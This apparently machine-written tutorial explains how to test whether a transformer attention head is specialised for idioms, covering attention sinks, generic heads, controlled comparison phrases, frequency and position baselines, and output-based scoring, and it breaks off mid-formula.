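# How to test whether an attention head is specialised for one kind of input

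## What an attention head does and what it means to call one specialised

An attention head is a small unit inside a language model that copies information from some positions in a text to others. Large models have hundreds or thousands of them. Researchers who inspect heads one at a time sometimes find one that responds to many inputs of the same kind, such as idioms or words that the model splits into several pieces, and call it specialised. They may be right, or the head may do the same thing on most text and they only looked at idioms.

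### From tokens to the head output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. Each layer adds its result to a running sum at every position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

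A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys together settle where the attention goes. Values settle what gets copied from there. The whole operation fits in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row for each position, and d is the number of components in a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for that query. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one for each query.

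Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 components a typical score would be around 8 in magnitude without the division. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

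Take the three tokens "kick", "the" and "bucket", and a made-up head with d = 4. At "bucket" the query is (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kick | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (2, 0) |
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| bucket | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

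The head's output at "bucket" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.245 × (0, 2), or about (1.42, 0.58). Most of it comes from "kick". At "the", the head can attend only to "kick" and "the". At "kick", it can attend only to "kick", so that weight is 1 whatever the key.

The head output is shorter than the vector in the residual stream (64 components against 512 in the original transformer), so a learned matrix, the output projection, maps it back to full length. Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding up the results. A layer's attention output is therefore a sum with one term per head, and a researcher can delete or replace one term without changing the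 others.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. Suppose the value of "kick" were (0.02, 0) instead of (2, 0). The weights would not change, so two thirds of the attention would still be on "kick". But the head output would be about (0.10, 0.58), and "kick" would contribute almost nothing to it. So "the head responds to this phrase" is ambiguous unless we specify whether the response is in the weights or in the output.

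### Attention sinks

Because its attention weights sum to one, a head must attend to something even when no visible token matches the query. In most trained models, the weight then goes to the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. A token that receives much attention but carries little relevant content is called an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues stress in their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) that heavy attention alone does not make a token a sink, since the token may be informative.

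*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the opening marker in a typical prompt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token took 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Giving the model a separate, learnable sink for spare attention helps only partly. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the new sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the sink.

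A sink lets a head stay idle. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends to the marker.

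Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that attention sinks are unavoidable for some tasks. In the proof, the task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at one trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must almost always put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position without the trigger. The same task requires no sink if the attention weights need not sum to one. Ran-Milo also notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly, so whether sinks form depends on the architecture.

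A head that puts most of its weight on the first token can still be specialised. A head that only processed idioms would do this on most pages. Ran-Milo reproduces a case from earlier work, a head in Llama 2 7B whose attention patterns vary on computer code but collapse onto the first token on Wikipedia text. The test is whether the head moves its attention away from the first token (the sink) for the target class, meaning the kind of input it is said to be specialised for, and keeps it there for everything else.

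### Four claims in one sentence

"This head is specialised for idioms" packs together four claims:

1. The head responds to most idioms.
2. It responds less to similar inputs that are not idioms.
3. The model uses the head for idioms.
4. The head does little else.

Calling a head specialised for idioms can involve several claims, and each needs its own evidence. To test whether the head responds to most idioms, researchers run many idioms through the model and report the response rate, which is the share of idioms on which the head's score passes a threshold fixed beforehand. To test whether it responds less to other inputs, they compare idioms with similar phrases that lack the figurative meaning, such as "kick the bucket" with "kick the bottle". The difference in response between the two classes is the head's selectivity. Neither measurement shows that anything later in the model depends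 on the head. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers remove or replace the head's output and observe what changes. Finding out what else the head does requires examining its behaviour on text without idioms.

A head is specialised, in the sense worth testing for, if it responds across the target class, responds less to comparison inputs, and produces output that the model uses to process that class. Also requiring that it do little else would rule out most heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of GPT-2 Small, a small early model, which estimated that around 10% of heads have a single job.

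A head that always attends to the previous token, and whose value vectors are all close to zero, would satisfy the claim about most idioms and fail the others. In "kick the bucket", it attends from "bucket" to "the", and it likewise attends within every other idiom of two tokens or more. But it also attends to the previous token in "kick the bottle" and in a tax form. Because it writes almost nothing to the residual stream, removing it would barely change the model's output. A display of its attention on fifty idioms would still look like evidence that it specialises in idioms.

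Published work can also support one of these claims without another. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), Oh, Huang and colleagues removed each head of Llama 3.2-1B in turn while the model processed 245 idioms. They called heads "idiomatic heads" if removing them made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. This is direct evidence that the model uses those heads for idioms, but it doesn't give a response rate, because a large effect on a third of the idioms could produce the same average as a modest effect on all of them.

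*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) reports effects separately for each of eight idioms. In the model Gemma 2 2B, one head (head 0 of layer 2) mattered for six of them. A head in layer 1 had a large effect on "kicked the bucket" and "a piece of cake", a slight one on "rocket science" and no appreciable effect on the other five, so a head can matter for some idioms without being specialised for idioms in general. The layer 2 head may not be specialised for idioms either. The six idioms it mattered for all contain "the" or "your" directly before a noun, as in "hit the sack" and "pulling your leg", while "a piece of cake" and "rocket science" do not. The head may be specialised for phrases of that form, or for familiar phrases of that form, more than for idioms. Gomes also found that two other heads active on "kicked the bucket" were only detecting "the" followed by a noun, a pattern that is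 also present when "the bucket" is meant literally.

### Generic heads that pass for specialised ones

A generic head is one whose response to the target class follows from something it does on most text. Four kinds cause most of the trouble:

- Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, so any phrase of several tokens sets them off.
- Heads resting on an attention sink put most of their weight on the first token; if a test sentence opens with the idiom and no marker precedes it, that token is the idiom's own first word.
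- Heads that point to rare words put most of their weight on the least common token in view, such as "kith" in "kith and kin".
- Induction heads continue repeated sequences: once a text has contained A followed by B, they raise the probability of B when A comes round again.

Induction heads have the most exact definition of the four. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output must raise the probability of that token. Because the sequence is random, the test doesn't depend on meaning. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token before it. If a prompt contains "kick the bucket" twice, then at the second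 "the" an induction head attends to the first "bucket" and makes "bucket" more likely. This looks like recall of the idiom, but the head would do the same with a repeated nonsense phrase.

Ferrando and colleagues list subword joiner heads, which attend only to earlier tokens of the same word when a word is split into several tokens. These heads would reasonably count as specialised. But at the second token of a two-token word, a subword joiner head and a previous-token head both attend to the token before, so testing more two-token words can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires longer words, or positions where the previous token belongs to a different word.

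### A running example

In this invented example, a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. A tester collects 200 English idioms, puts each in the middle of its own sentence and runs the sentences through the model. For each head, the tester records the total attention from the idiom's last token to the idiom's earlier tokens. A total of 0.3 or more counts as a response, a threshold the tester chose before seeing any results. One of the high-scoring heads, in layer 12, responds to 160 of the 200 idioms, a response rate of 80%. This is the candidate head, meaning that the tester has picked it by its score but has not yet tested it.

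An 80% response rate supports the claim that the head responds to most idioms, but nothing further. A perfect previous-token head would respond to all 200, because the token before an idiom's last token is itself part of the idiom. A head that spreads its attention evenly can also pass. If a four-token idiom ends at the tenth token of a sentence, such a head gives each visible token 0.1, so the idiom's three earlier tokens together reach the threshold of 0.3. The tester has not yet tried literal phrases, removed the head, or looked at what it does on ordinary prose. If the head also responds to 158 of 200 literal phrases of the same length and structure, its 160 responses to idioms would be evidence that it responds to phrases of that kind, but not that it is specialised for idioms.

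## Choose inputs that rule out frequency, position and length

Besides differing in meaning from ordinary phrases, many idioms contain uncommon words. Their words also tend to keep the same order and spacing, and they may be longer than the phrases a tester compares them with. The candidate head in layer 12 responds to most idioms, but a head that tracks any one of these properties could do the same. To find out whether the candidate head responds to idioms as such, the tester needs a comparison class of phrases that share these properties but are not idioms.

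### Deciding what counts as an idiom

The tester should write down what belongs in the target class before looking at any heads. Otherwise, they could dismiss any idiom the head ignores as not really an idiom. *MAGPIE* (Haagsma, Bos and Nissim, 2020), a large corpus of English idioms, defines an idiom as a conventional expression of several words whose wording is at least partly fixed and whose meaning does not follow from its parts. Its 2,007 candidate idioms each appear in the Oxford Dictionary of English Idioms and in at least one of two online dictionaries. A random sample from a list like this is safer than 200 idioms chosen from memory, which would probably be the colourful ones.

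"Salt and pepper" is a fixed, conventional phrase like "kick the bucket", but its meaning is literal. If a head responds to it as strongly as to "kick the bucket", the head is specialised for set phrases at most, not for idioms. The comparison class should therefore include set phrases with literal meanings. If it contained only phrases that people almost never write, a head that responds to any familiar phrase could look specialised for idioms.

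The tester also has to decide whether the target class is a set of expressions or only their figurative uses. Haagsma and colleagues coined the term "potentially idiomatic expression" because a phrase such as "see the light" can be figurative in one sentence and literal in the next. A head that responds to the phrase in both sentences can't be specialised for figurative use, though it may still be specialised for the expression as a stored sequence of words. Literal uses can therefore test a claim about figurative meaning.

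### The same phrase used literally

Comparing figurative and literal uses of one phrase controls more at once than any other comparison, because the phrase's tokens, length and frequency stay the same. But a left-to-right model masks later tokens, so the context that shows which meaning is intended has to come before the phrase. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) gives the example "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over", where nothing up to "bucket" rules out the figurative meaning, dying. If the figurative sentence also opens with "When I kicked the bucket", the attention weights at "bucket" will be identical in the two sentences, and we could not conclude anything about the head from finding no difference.

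MAGPIE is the obvious source of paired figurative and literal uses. It contains 56,622 instances of 1,756 idioms, mostly from the British National Corpus, and about 71% of the instances are figurative. Few of the idioms are evenly split between the two uses. Haagsma and colleagues found 1,035 that occur only figuratively, 17 that occur only literally, and 81 whose figurative share is between 40% and 60%. Comparing all the figurative instances with all the literal ones would therefore mostly compare different idioms. The two groups would also differ in genre, since the figurative share is 87% in parliamentary transcripts and 38% in transcripts of live demonstrations. A head that responds to political vocabulary could then be mistaken for an idiom head. Comparing the two uses of each idiom within one genre avoids both problems but leaves far fewer items.

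The wording often changes as well. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) point out in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* that MAGPIE accepts variants of each idiom and that most of its literal instances alter the form, as in "kicked the tin bucket". Such differences can affect attention. Dankers and colleagues ran about 37,000 MAGPIE instances through models that translate English into seven European languages. In the part of the model that reads the English sentence, the other words of a phrase attended more to its noun when the phrase was figurative. When the researchers kept only the 17,000 instances with the standard wording, figurative uses no longer had consistently higher attention weights than literal ones. The difference remained for figurative phrases that the model paraphrased instead of translating word for word.

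Dankers and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only idioms that occur both figuratively and literally. They repeated it again on phrases of one fixed length, because the figurative phrases had been longer by 0.69 words on average. The difference remained in both checks. The effect is probably real, at least where the model treats the phrase as an idiom, but some of what they first measured came from the wording. They measured attention across this part of the model, not in single heads, which could be affected more or less than the average.

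Newer datasets keep the wording the same but introduce other differences. Mi and colleagues built DICE, which has 402 idioms in the same form in 1,033 literal and 1,033 figurative sentences. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which linguists checked, while the figurative ones come from existing corpora. As a result, the literal sentences average 15.4 words and the figurative ones 28.1. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and a four-word idiom ends each sentence. Counting words as tokens, the idiom's first three words would get 3/15.4, or 0.19, of the attention in a literal sentence of average length and 3/28.1, or 0.11, in a figurative one. The head would seem specialised for literal uses, and the same effect could hide a real specialisation for figurative ones.

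Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026), in *IdioLink*, used one language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write both the literal and the figurative texts, on the same ten topics for every idiom. This removes differences in authorship and topic, but the text is artificial. They kept only idioms that occur at least 30 times in MAGPIE and are figurative in 25% to 75% of those occurrences. After they removed a few by hand, 107 remained. A tester would still have to check that each text makes clear before the phrase, not after it, whether the phrase is literal or figurative.

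All of these datasets need cleaning before use. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) describes dropping 3,944 of MAGPIE's 48,395 distinct sentences because the confidence in their labels was below 99%. Of the remaining words, 2,016 had the wrong position recorded. In a test of attention heads, a wrong position would lead you to read the score at the wrong token.

Some idioms, such as "kith and kin" in English, have no literal use. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. About 80% of them have a literal counterpart, but none of the Vietnamese ones do. For idioms with no literal use, the comparison has to use other phrases.

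### Ordinary phrases, swapped words and paraphrases

Each kind of comparison phrase keeps some properties of the idiom and lets others vary. For a figurative "kick the bucket", the options look like this:

| Comparison phrase | Stays the same | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| "kick the bucket", about a real bucket | Tokens, length, phrase frequency | Preceding text, predictability of "bucket" |
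| "open the window" | Length, grammatical form | Frequency of the tokens and of the phrase, predictability |
| "lift the basket", if the token counts agree | Length, form, token frequency | Phrase frequency, predictability |
| "kick the pail" | Form and most of the tokens | Phrase frequency, predictability |
| "die" | Meaning, preceding text | Length, tokens, every kind of frequency |

Length should be measured in tokens, using the model's own tokenizer. The score in the running example is higher for longer phrases even when a head spreads its attention evenly. Replacing the idiom with the comparison phrase in the same sentence keeps the position and the preceding text the same, but the new sentence has to read naturally.

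Dividing by length is a weaker remedy. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, added up the attention that all tokens in an input give to one token of interest, and divided by the number of tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, the sum is always 1, so the score is 1/n and falls as the text gets longer. Dividing by what an even spread would give is better. If three of the ten visible tokens are earlier tokens in the same phrase, an even spread gives them 0.3 of the attention, so a score of 0.6 is twice the even share.

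Swapping one word is a popular control, but it can also change how familiar a phrase is. Gomes replaced single words in eight idioms with similar ones, turning "a piece of cake" into "a slice of cake" and "missed the boat" into "missed the sailboat". This keeps the grammar and most of the words, but many of the swaps turn a familiar phrase into an unfamiliar one. For example, "missed the boat" is far more common in print than "missed the sailboat". A head that links words which often occur together would respond less after such a swap, whether or not the original was an idiom.

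One of Gomes's own results could also come from a head that had stored many frequent word pairs, some of which happen to belong to idioms. In the head that mattered for six of the eight idioms, the query at "bucket" had a dot product of 72 with the key at "kicked", but 50 with "hit", 22 with "faced" and 10 with "missed". For the other three idioms in the comparison, the idiom's own verb also had the highest product. Gomes concludes that the head has no general direction for idioms, only a separate one for each pair of words. Testing literal pairs such as "missed" and "train" would help to show whether the head is specialised for idioms or stores frequent pairs of any kind, but Gomes did not include any.

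Oh and colleagues compared idioms with literal and figurative paraphrases, such as "kick the container" and "die" for "kick the bucket". Removing the output of early layers did more damage to the idioms than to either paraphrase, and they concluded that these layers are specifically important for idioms. I am more cautious about that inference than they are.

 

"Kick the container" is a much less familiar phrase than "kick the bucket", and "die" is a single word, so there are no words for attention to combine. Phrase frequency or length could therefore explain the results of this comparison. Oh and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same idioms after a figurative or a literal context. Removing early attention layers lowered the probability of figurative continuations by up to 0.33 after a figurative context and by up to 0.32 after a literal one. This suggests that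 early attention processes the expression similarly whether it is used figuratively or literally. The experiment removed whole layers, so individual heads could still differ.

### Three kinds of frequency

"Matched on frequency" can mean three different things.

Token frequency is how often each token occurs in a large body of text. For a phrase, the tester can average the counts of its tokens or use the count of the rarest one. The rarest token's count is usually more informative, because some heads will attend to a phrase that contains just one unusual word. Tokenizers often split a rare word into several common pieces, so the tester has to count tokens rather than dictionary words.

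Phrase frequency is how often an exact sequence of words occurs. "Kick the bucket" is much rarer than any of the words in it, which are all fairly common.

The predictability of the last token is the probability that the model gives it, given everything before it. Researchers usually express this as surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ p(last token | all preceding tokens)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of such terms:

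p(kith and kin) = p(kith) × p(and | kith) × p(kin | kith and)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "kith" has a probability of one in ten million, "and" follows it with probability 0.9, and "kin" comes next with probability 0.98. The phrase and its first word are both extremely rare, but its last word has a surprisal of only 0.03 bits. If "bucket" follows "kick the" one time in 50, its surprisal is 5.6 bits. A tester who matches phrases only on frequency could pair two that differ this much at the token where the score is read.

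Unlike the other two properties, predictability also depends on context. "Bucket" is more likely to follow "kicked the" after a paragraph about a dying man than after one about football. Comparing figurative and literal uses therefore holds the other two properties fixed but not predictability. The tester can compute the word's surprisal in each sentence and keep pairs in which it is similar.

Mi and colleagues asked language models to label idioms as figurative or literal, and found that phrase frequency and sentence probability had different effects. Models that could do the task at all were more accurate on sentences to which they assigned higher probability. For frequent idioms, there was a trade-off between accuracy on figurative uses and accuracy on literal ones. The study tested the models' answers, not their attention heads, but its results are a reason not to use frequency as a substitute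 for probability, or the reverse.

### A head that points to rare words

The generic head most likely to be mistaken for an idiom detector is one that attends to rare tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied small transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French, each with 48 heads in the encoder. In every model, one first-layer head attended most strongly to the least frequent tokens in the sentence, and it contributed much more to the output than the other heads in that layer.

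In the model trained on film subtitles, the head put its largest weight on the rarest token in 66% of eligible sentences, and on one of the two rarest in 83%. A sentence was eligible if its rarest token was outside the 500 most common. In models trained on a standard translation dataset, the head put its largest weight on one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of eligible sentences. These sentences were longer, averaging 24 tokens against 8 for the subtitles. A token picked at random would be one of the two rarest about 25% of the time in a sentence of 8 tokens and about 8% of the time in one of 24, so relative to chance, the head did at least as well on the longer sentences.

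Suppose a text-generating model has a head like this, and the tester runs "She told him not to spill the beans" through it. At "beans", the rarest earlier token is probably "spill", so the head attends to "spill", and the score counts this as attention within the idiom. If the tester replaces the idiom with "see the man", the rarest earlier token is outside the phrase and the score is low. Over 200 idioms and 200 such phrases, the head would look highly selective for idioms, and a display of its attention would link "beans" to "spill", as it might for a head that recognised the idiom. But the head would also attend to "spill" if the sentence were about someone spilling real beans.

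Literal uses of the idiom, or ordinary phrases with equally rare tokens, would show that this head responds to rarity rather than to the idiom. A third check is to put an even rarer word earlier in the sentence, for example by replacing "him" with an unusual surname that the tokenizer keeps whole. If the head responds to rarity, its attention should move to the surname, but there is no particular reason to expect this if it recognises the idiom.

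### What a position baseline removes

Two words in a given relation are often the same distance apart, so a head can find the right word without tracking the relation. Voita and colleagues checked for this when they looked for heads that follow grammar. For each relation, such as that between a verb and its object, they counted how often a head's largest weight fell on the correct word. They then counted how often a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation would be right. They called a head syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than the rule's.

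*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) made the same comparison for the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. The paper's "fixed-offset" baseline always picks the word a set number of places to the left or right. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on a larger BERT and a related model, RoBERTa.

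| Relation | Source | Best head (%) | Position rule (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to object | Voita and colleagues | 78 | 41 | 37 |
| Noun to adjective | Voita and colleagues | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| Direct object | Clark and colleagues | 86.8 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| Noun compound | Clark and colleagues | 70.4 | 70.2 | 0.2 |
| Verb particle | Clark and colleagues | 99.1 | 91.4 | 7.7 |
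| Object | Htut and colleagues | 86.4 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
| Adjective | Htut and colleagues | 84.0 | 78.7 | 5.3 |

The best heads for objects and for adjectives in Voita's models have similar accuracies, 78% and 74%, but only the object head is far above its baseline, given in the middle column of percentages. English adjectives usually stand right before their nouns, so a head that always attended to the previous word would do nearly as well as the best adjective head. Objects stand at varying distances from their verbs, and attending at a fixed distance finds at most 41% of them. The highest accuracy in the table, 99.1% for particles such as "up" in "give up", is among the less impressive results, because always attending to the previous word already gets 91.4%.

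Htut and colleagues added a BERT with random weights as a second baseline, which reached 12.9% for objects and 11.1% for adjectives. The best adjective head beats this baseline by about 73 points but beats the position baseline by only about 5, so a comparison with just the untrained model would have hidden how little the head improves on position. They concluded that some heads specialise in single relations, but that no head recovers the grammar of whole sentences much better than a trivial rule.

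A small difference from the baseline doesn't prove that a head follows position. A head that scores 74% and a rule that scores 72% could be right about different sentences. Cases where the rule fails, such as adjectives that are not next to their nouns, can show whether the head does more than follow position. Kovaleva and colleagues used a similar test for links between words that share a semantic frame, such as a verb of selling and the buyer. They dropped every sentence in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart, which left 473 sentences. Two of BERT's 144 heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on the linked words. The paper notes that both are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but the top two of 144 heads will be above it almost by definition, so the exclusion of neighbouring words is the more convincing part of the design.

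To rule out position when testing on idioms, the tester can leave attention to the previous token out of the score. In "kick the bucket", only the attention from "bucket" to "kick" would count. A previous-token head would then respond to almost none of the 200 idioms. This version of the test has to exclude two-token idioms, because they have no earlier token left to score.

### A null result on rare tokens

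In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) tested whether larger language models also send rare tokens through particular heads like Voita's. Liu found no sign of this in GPT-2 XL or the Pythia models, which are older models with public weights.

Liu matched each rare token with a common one by length (to within one character), part of speech, position in the sentence (beginning, middle or end) and, where possible, grammatical role. Each pair appeared in 20 contexts from different kinds of writing. These controls are sensible, but they leave out predictability, and rare tokens are usually harder to predict. Liu also defines "rare" in two ways. In the appendix, a rare token occurs fewer than 100 times in a large web corpus and a common one more than 10,000 times. In the main text, Liu splits a sample of 25,088 tokens at the median frequency, which is a much milder contrast.

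Liu had identified a small group of neurons in the last feed-forward layer that have an unusually large influence on how well the model predicts rare tokens. If some heads carried rare tokens to these neurons, removing one of those heads should reduce the neurons' activity more than removing another head would. In Pythia-410M, removing the most influential single head reduced the activity by 7.8%, and removing a random head reduced it by 7.1%. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42.1%. The results for GPT-2 XL were similar, at 8.2%, 7.4% and 45.3%.

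So these neurons depend on attention, but hardly more on any one head than on another. By chance alone, the most influential head in a large set should have more effect than a random one. Here it barely does, which makes the result stronger than it may look.

A candidate head may still be a rare-word head, even if rare tokens in general have no dedicated route through the model. Liu measured what happens to certain neurons when a head is removed, whereas Voita and colleagues measured where a head attends. A head could attend to the rarest token every time and still have little effect on those neurons, either because it affects something else or because other heads do the same job, a possibility that Liu acknowledges. Liu did compare attention directly and found that the patterns for rare and common tokens were highly correlated (0.89), but an overall correlation could hide one unusual head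 among hundreds. Liu's result also doesn't cover idioms, because the pairs were single tokens.

### Matching, stratifying and regression

In the running example, the tester now puts 200 ordinary phrases, with the same numbers of tokens as the idioms, in the same sentences. The head responds to 60 of them, or 30%, compared with 80% of the idioms. The 50-point gap rules out a previous-token head, which would have responded to every phrase in both sets. However, the tester has not matched the phrases to the idioms on frequency, and most of the phrases consist of common words.

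The tester therefore draws a second set of 200 ordinary phrases, matching each idiom with a phrase whose rarest token is about as common as the idiom's. The head responds to 152 of these, or 76%. The gap between idioms and ordinary phrases has fallen from 50 percentage points to 4, a difference of 8 phrases that could easily be chance. Most of the head's apparent response to idioms was a response to something that phrases with rare tokens have in common.

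This method is called matching, and its main advantage is that anyone can read the pairs and object to them. It also requires no assumption about how frequency affects the response. Its drawback is that some items have no partner. Five possible lengths, three positions and three levels for each of the three kinds of frequency give 405 combinations, and a tester with 200 idioms will not find a good ordinary phrase for every idiom. Dropping the idioms without partners usually removes the most unusual ones, and the result then holds only for those that remain.

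Stratifying would have given the same answer without a second set of phrases. The tester sorts the original items by whether they contain a rare token, and compares idioms with ordinary phrases inside each group:

| | Idioms | Ordinary phrases |
|---|---|---|
| With a rare token | 155 of 165 (94%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Common tokens only | 5 of 35 (14%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All | 160 of 200 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

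Within each group the gap is about 4 points. The gap in the bottom row is 50 points because 165 of the idioms contain a rare token and only 50 of the ordinary phrases do. If 165 of the ordinary phrases also contained one, the head would respond to 0.90 × 165 + 0.10 × 35 = 152 of the 200, or 76%.

Stratifying uses every item and shows whether the gap is larger in one group than in another, which a single matched comparison can hide. But the groups are coarse, so if the idioms in the top row contain rarer tokens than the ordinary phrases there, some of the remaining 4 points may still be due to frequency. Finer groups reduce this problem but, like matching, soon leave too few items to compare.

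Regression handles several properties at once by fitting an equation to all the items. For a yes-or-no response, the usual choice is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × idiom + b₂ × token frequency + b₃ × phrase frequency + b₄ × surprisal + b₅ × length + b₆ × position

Here p is the probability that the head responds, and "idiom" is 1 for idioms and 0 for other phrases. The coefficient b₁ measures the difference between idioms and other phrases after adjusting for the other terms. In the running example, the odds of a response are 160 to 40 for idioms and 60 to 140 for ordinary phrases, so the odds for idioms are 9.3 times as high. Adding a term for rare tokens to the equation reduces that ratio to about 1.6.

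The regression gives a value for b₁ even when the data can't support one. If hardly any ordinary phrases have tokens as rare as those in the idioms, b₁ depends on extending the fitted line into a range with few or no ordinary phrases, and the output doesn't show this. Matching reveals the gap, because the tester can't find ordinary phrases to pair with the idioms. The three kinds of frequency also tend to rise and fall together, so their coefficients are hard to separate with a few hundred items. A reasonable order is to match on length and position, which is easy, then check that the idioms and ordinary phrases overlap in frequency, and only then fit a regression.

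None of the three methods adjusts for a property that the tester did not measure. For example, idioms may be more vivid than ordinary phrases, or appear more often in headlines and song lyrics, and matching the two sets on token counts does not remove those differences.

A tester can also control for too much. The last word of an idiom may be predictable because the model has recognised the idiom, perhaps with the help of the head under test. Holding surprisal fixed would then remove part of the effect being tested. Controlling for phrase frequency has the same problem, since being conventional is part of what makes an expression an idiom. Controls for token frequency, length and position don't have this problem and belong in every comparison. For surprisal and phrase frequency, the tester can report the gap with and without the control. If the gap disappears only when surprisal is held fixed,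 the head may be responding to predictable endings or helping to make them predictable, and choosing better phrases won't show which.

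## Measure how strongly and how often the head responds

The tester in the running example scored each phrase by the total attention from its last token to its earlier tokens, and counted a response when that total reached 0.3. A different score could rank the model's 1,024 heads differently, and a different threshold could change the count from 160 responses to 100 or 190. Testers usually score a head by its attention weights, the token it attends to most, the size of its output, or its direct effect on the model's prediction.

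### Attention weights and the most attended token

The simplest score is the sum of the attention weights on chosen tokens. It takes one run of the model per phrase and shows which positions the head reads from. A variant counts a response if the token with the largest weight belongs to the phrase. This avoids choosing a threshold for each phrase, but it ignores how far that weight exceeds the others. A head with a weight of 0.26 on "spill" and slightly less on each of three other tokens counts the same as a head with 0.95 on "spill".

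Neither score takes the value vectors into account. Suppose the model is processing "She told him not to spill the beans", with a marker at the start, and an invented head has these weights at "beans":

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| "spill" | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.600 |
| "the" | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
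| All other tokens | 0.04 | 1.50 | 0.060 |

The marker gets 70% of the attention but accounts for less than 5% of the total in the last column, because its value vector is close to zero. "Spill" gets 20% of the attention and accounts for 79% of the total. Both attention scores would miss this response, because the idiom's earlier tokens get only 26% of the attention and the most attended token is the marker. The scores could also indicate a strong response where there is little, if the value vector at "spill" is close to zero.

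The marker's short value vector is realistic. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that the first token's value vector is close to zero across several models with ordinary softmax attention. If the first token has weight s, the head output is therefore roughly (1 − s) times a weighted average of the other value vectors. If s rose from the table's 0.70 to 0.95 and the other weights kept their proportions, the output would shrink to about a sixth of its size.

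Some newer models need a different calculation. As Fu and colleagues explain, Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. A head could put 0.9 of its attention on "spill" while its gate is 0.02, so the tester has to measure the output after the gate. GPT-OSS has a learned sink with no value vector, so the weights on the actual tokens can sum to much less than one.

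### The size of the output

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring what each token contributes to the head's output:

contribution of token j at position i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

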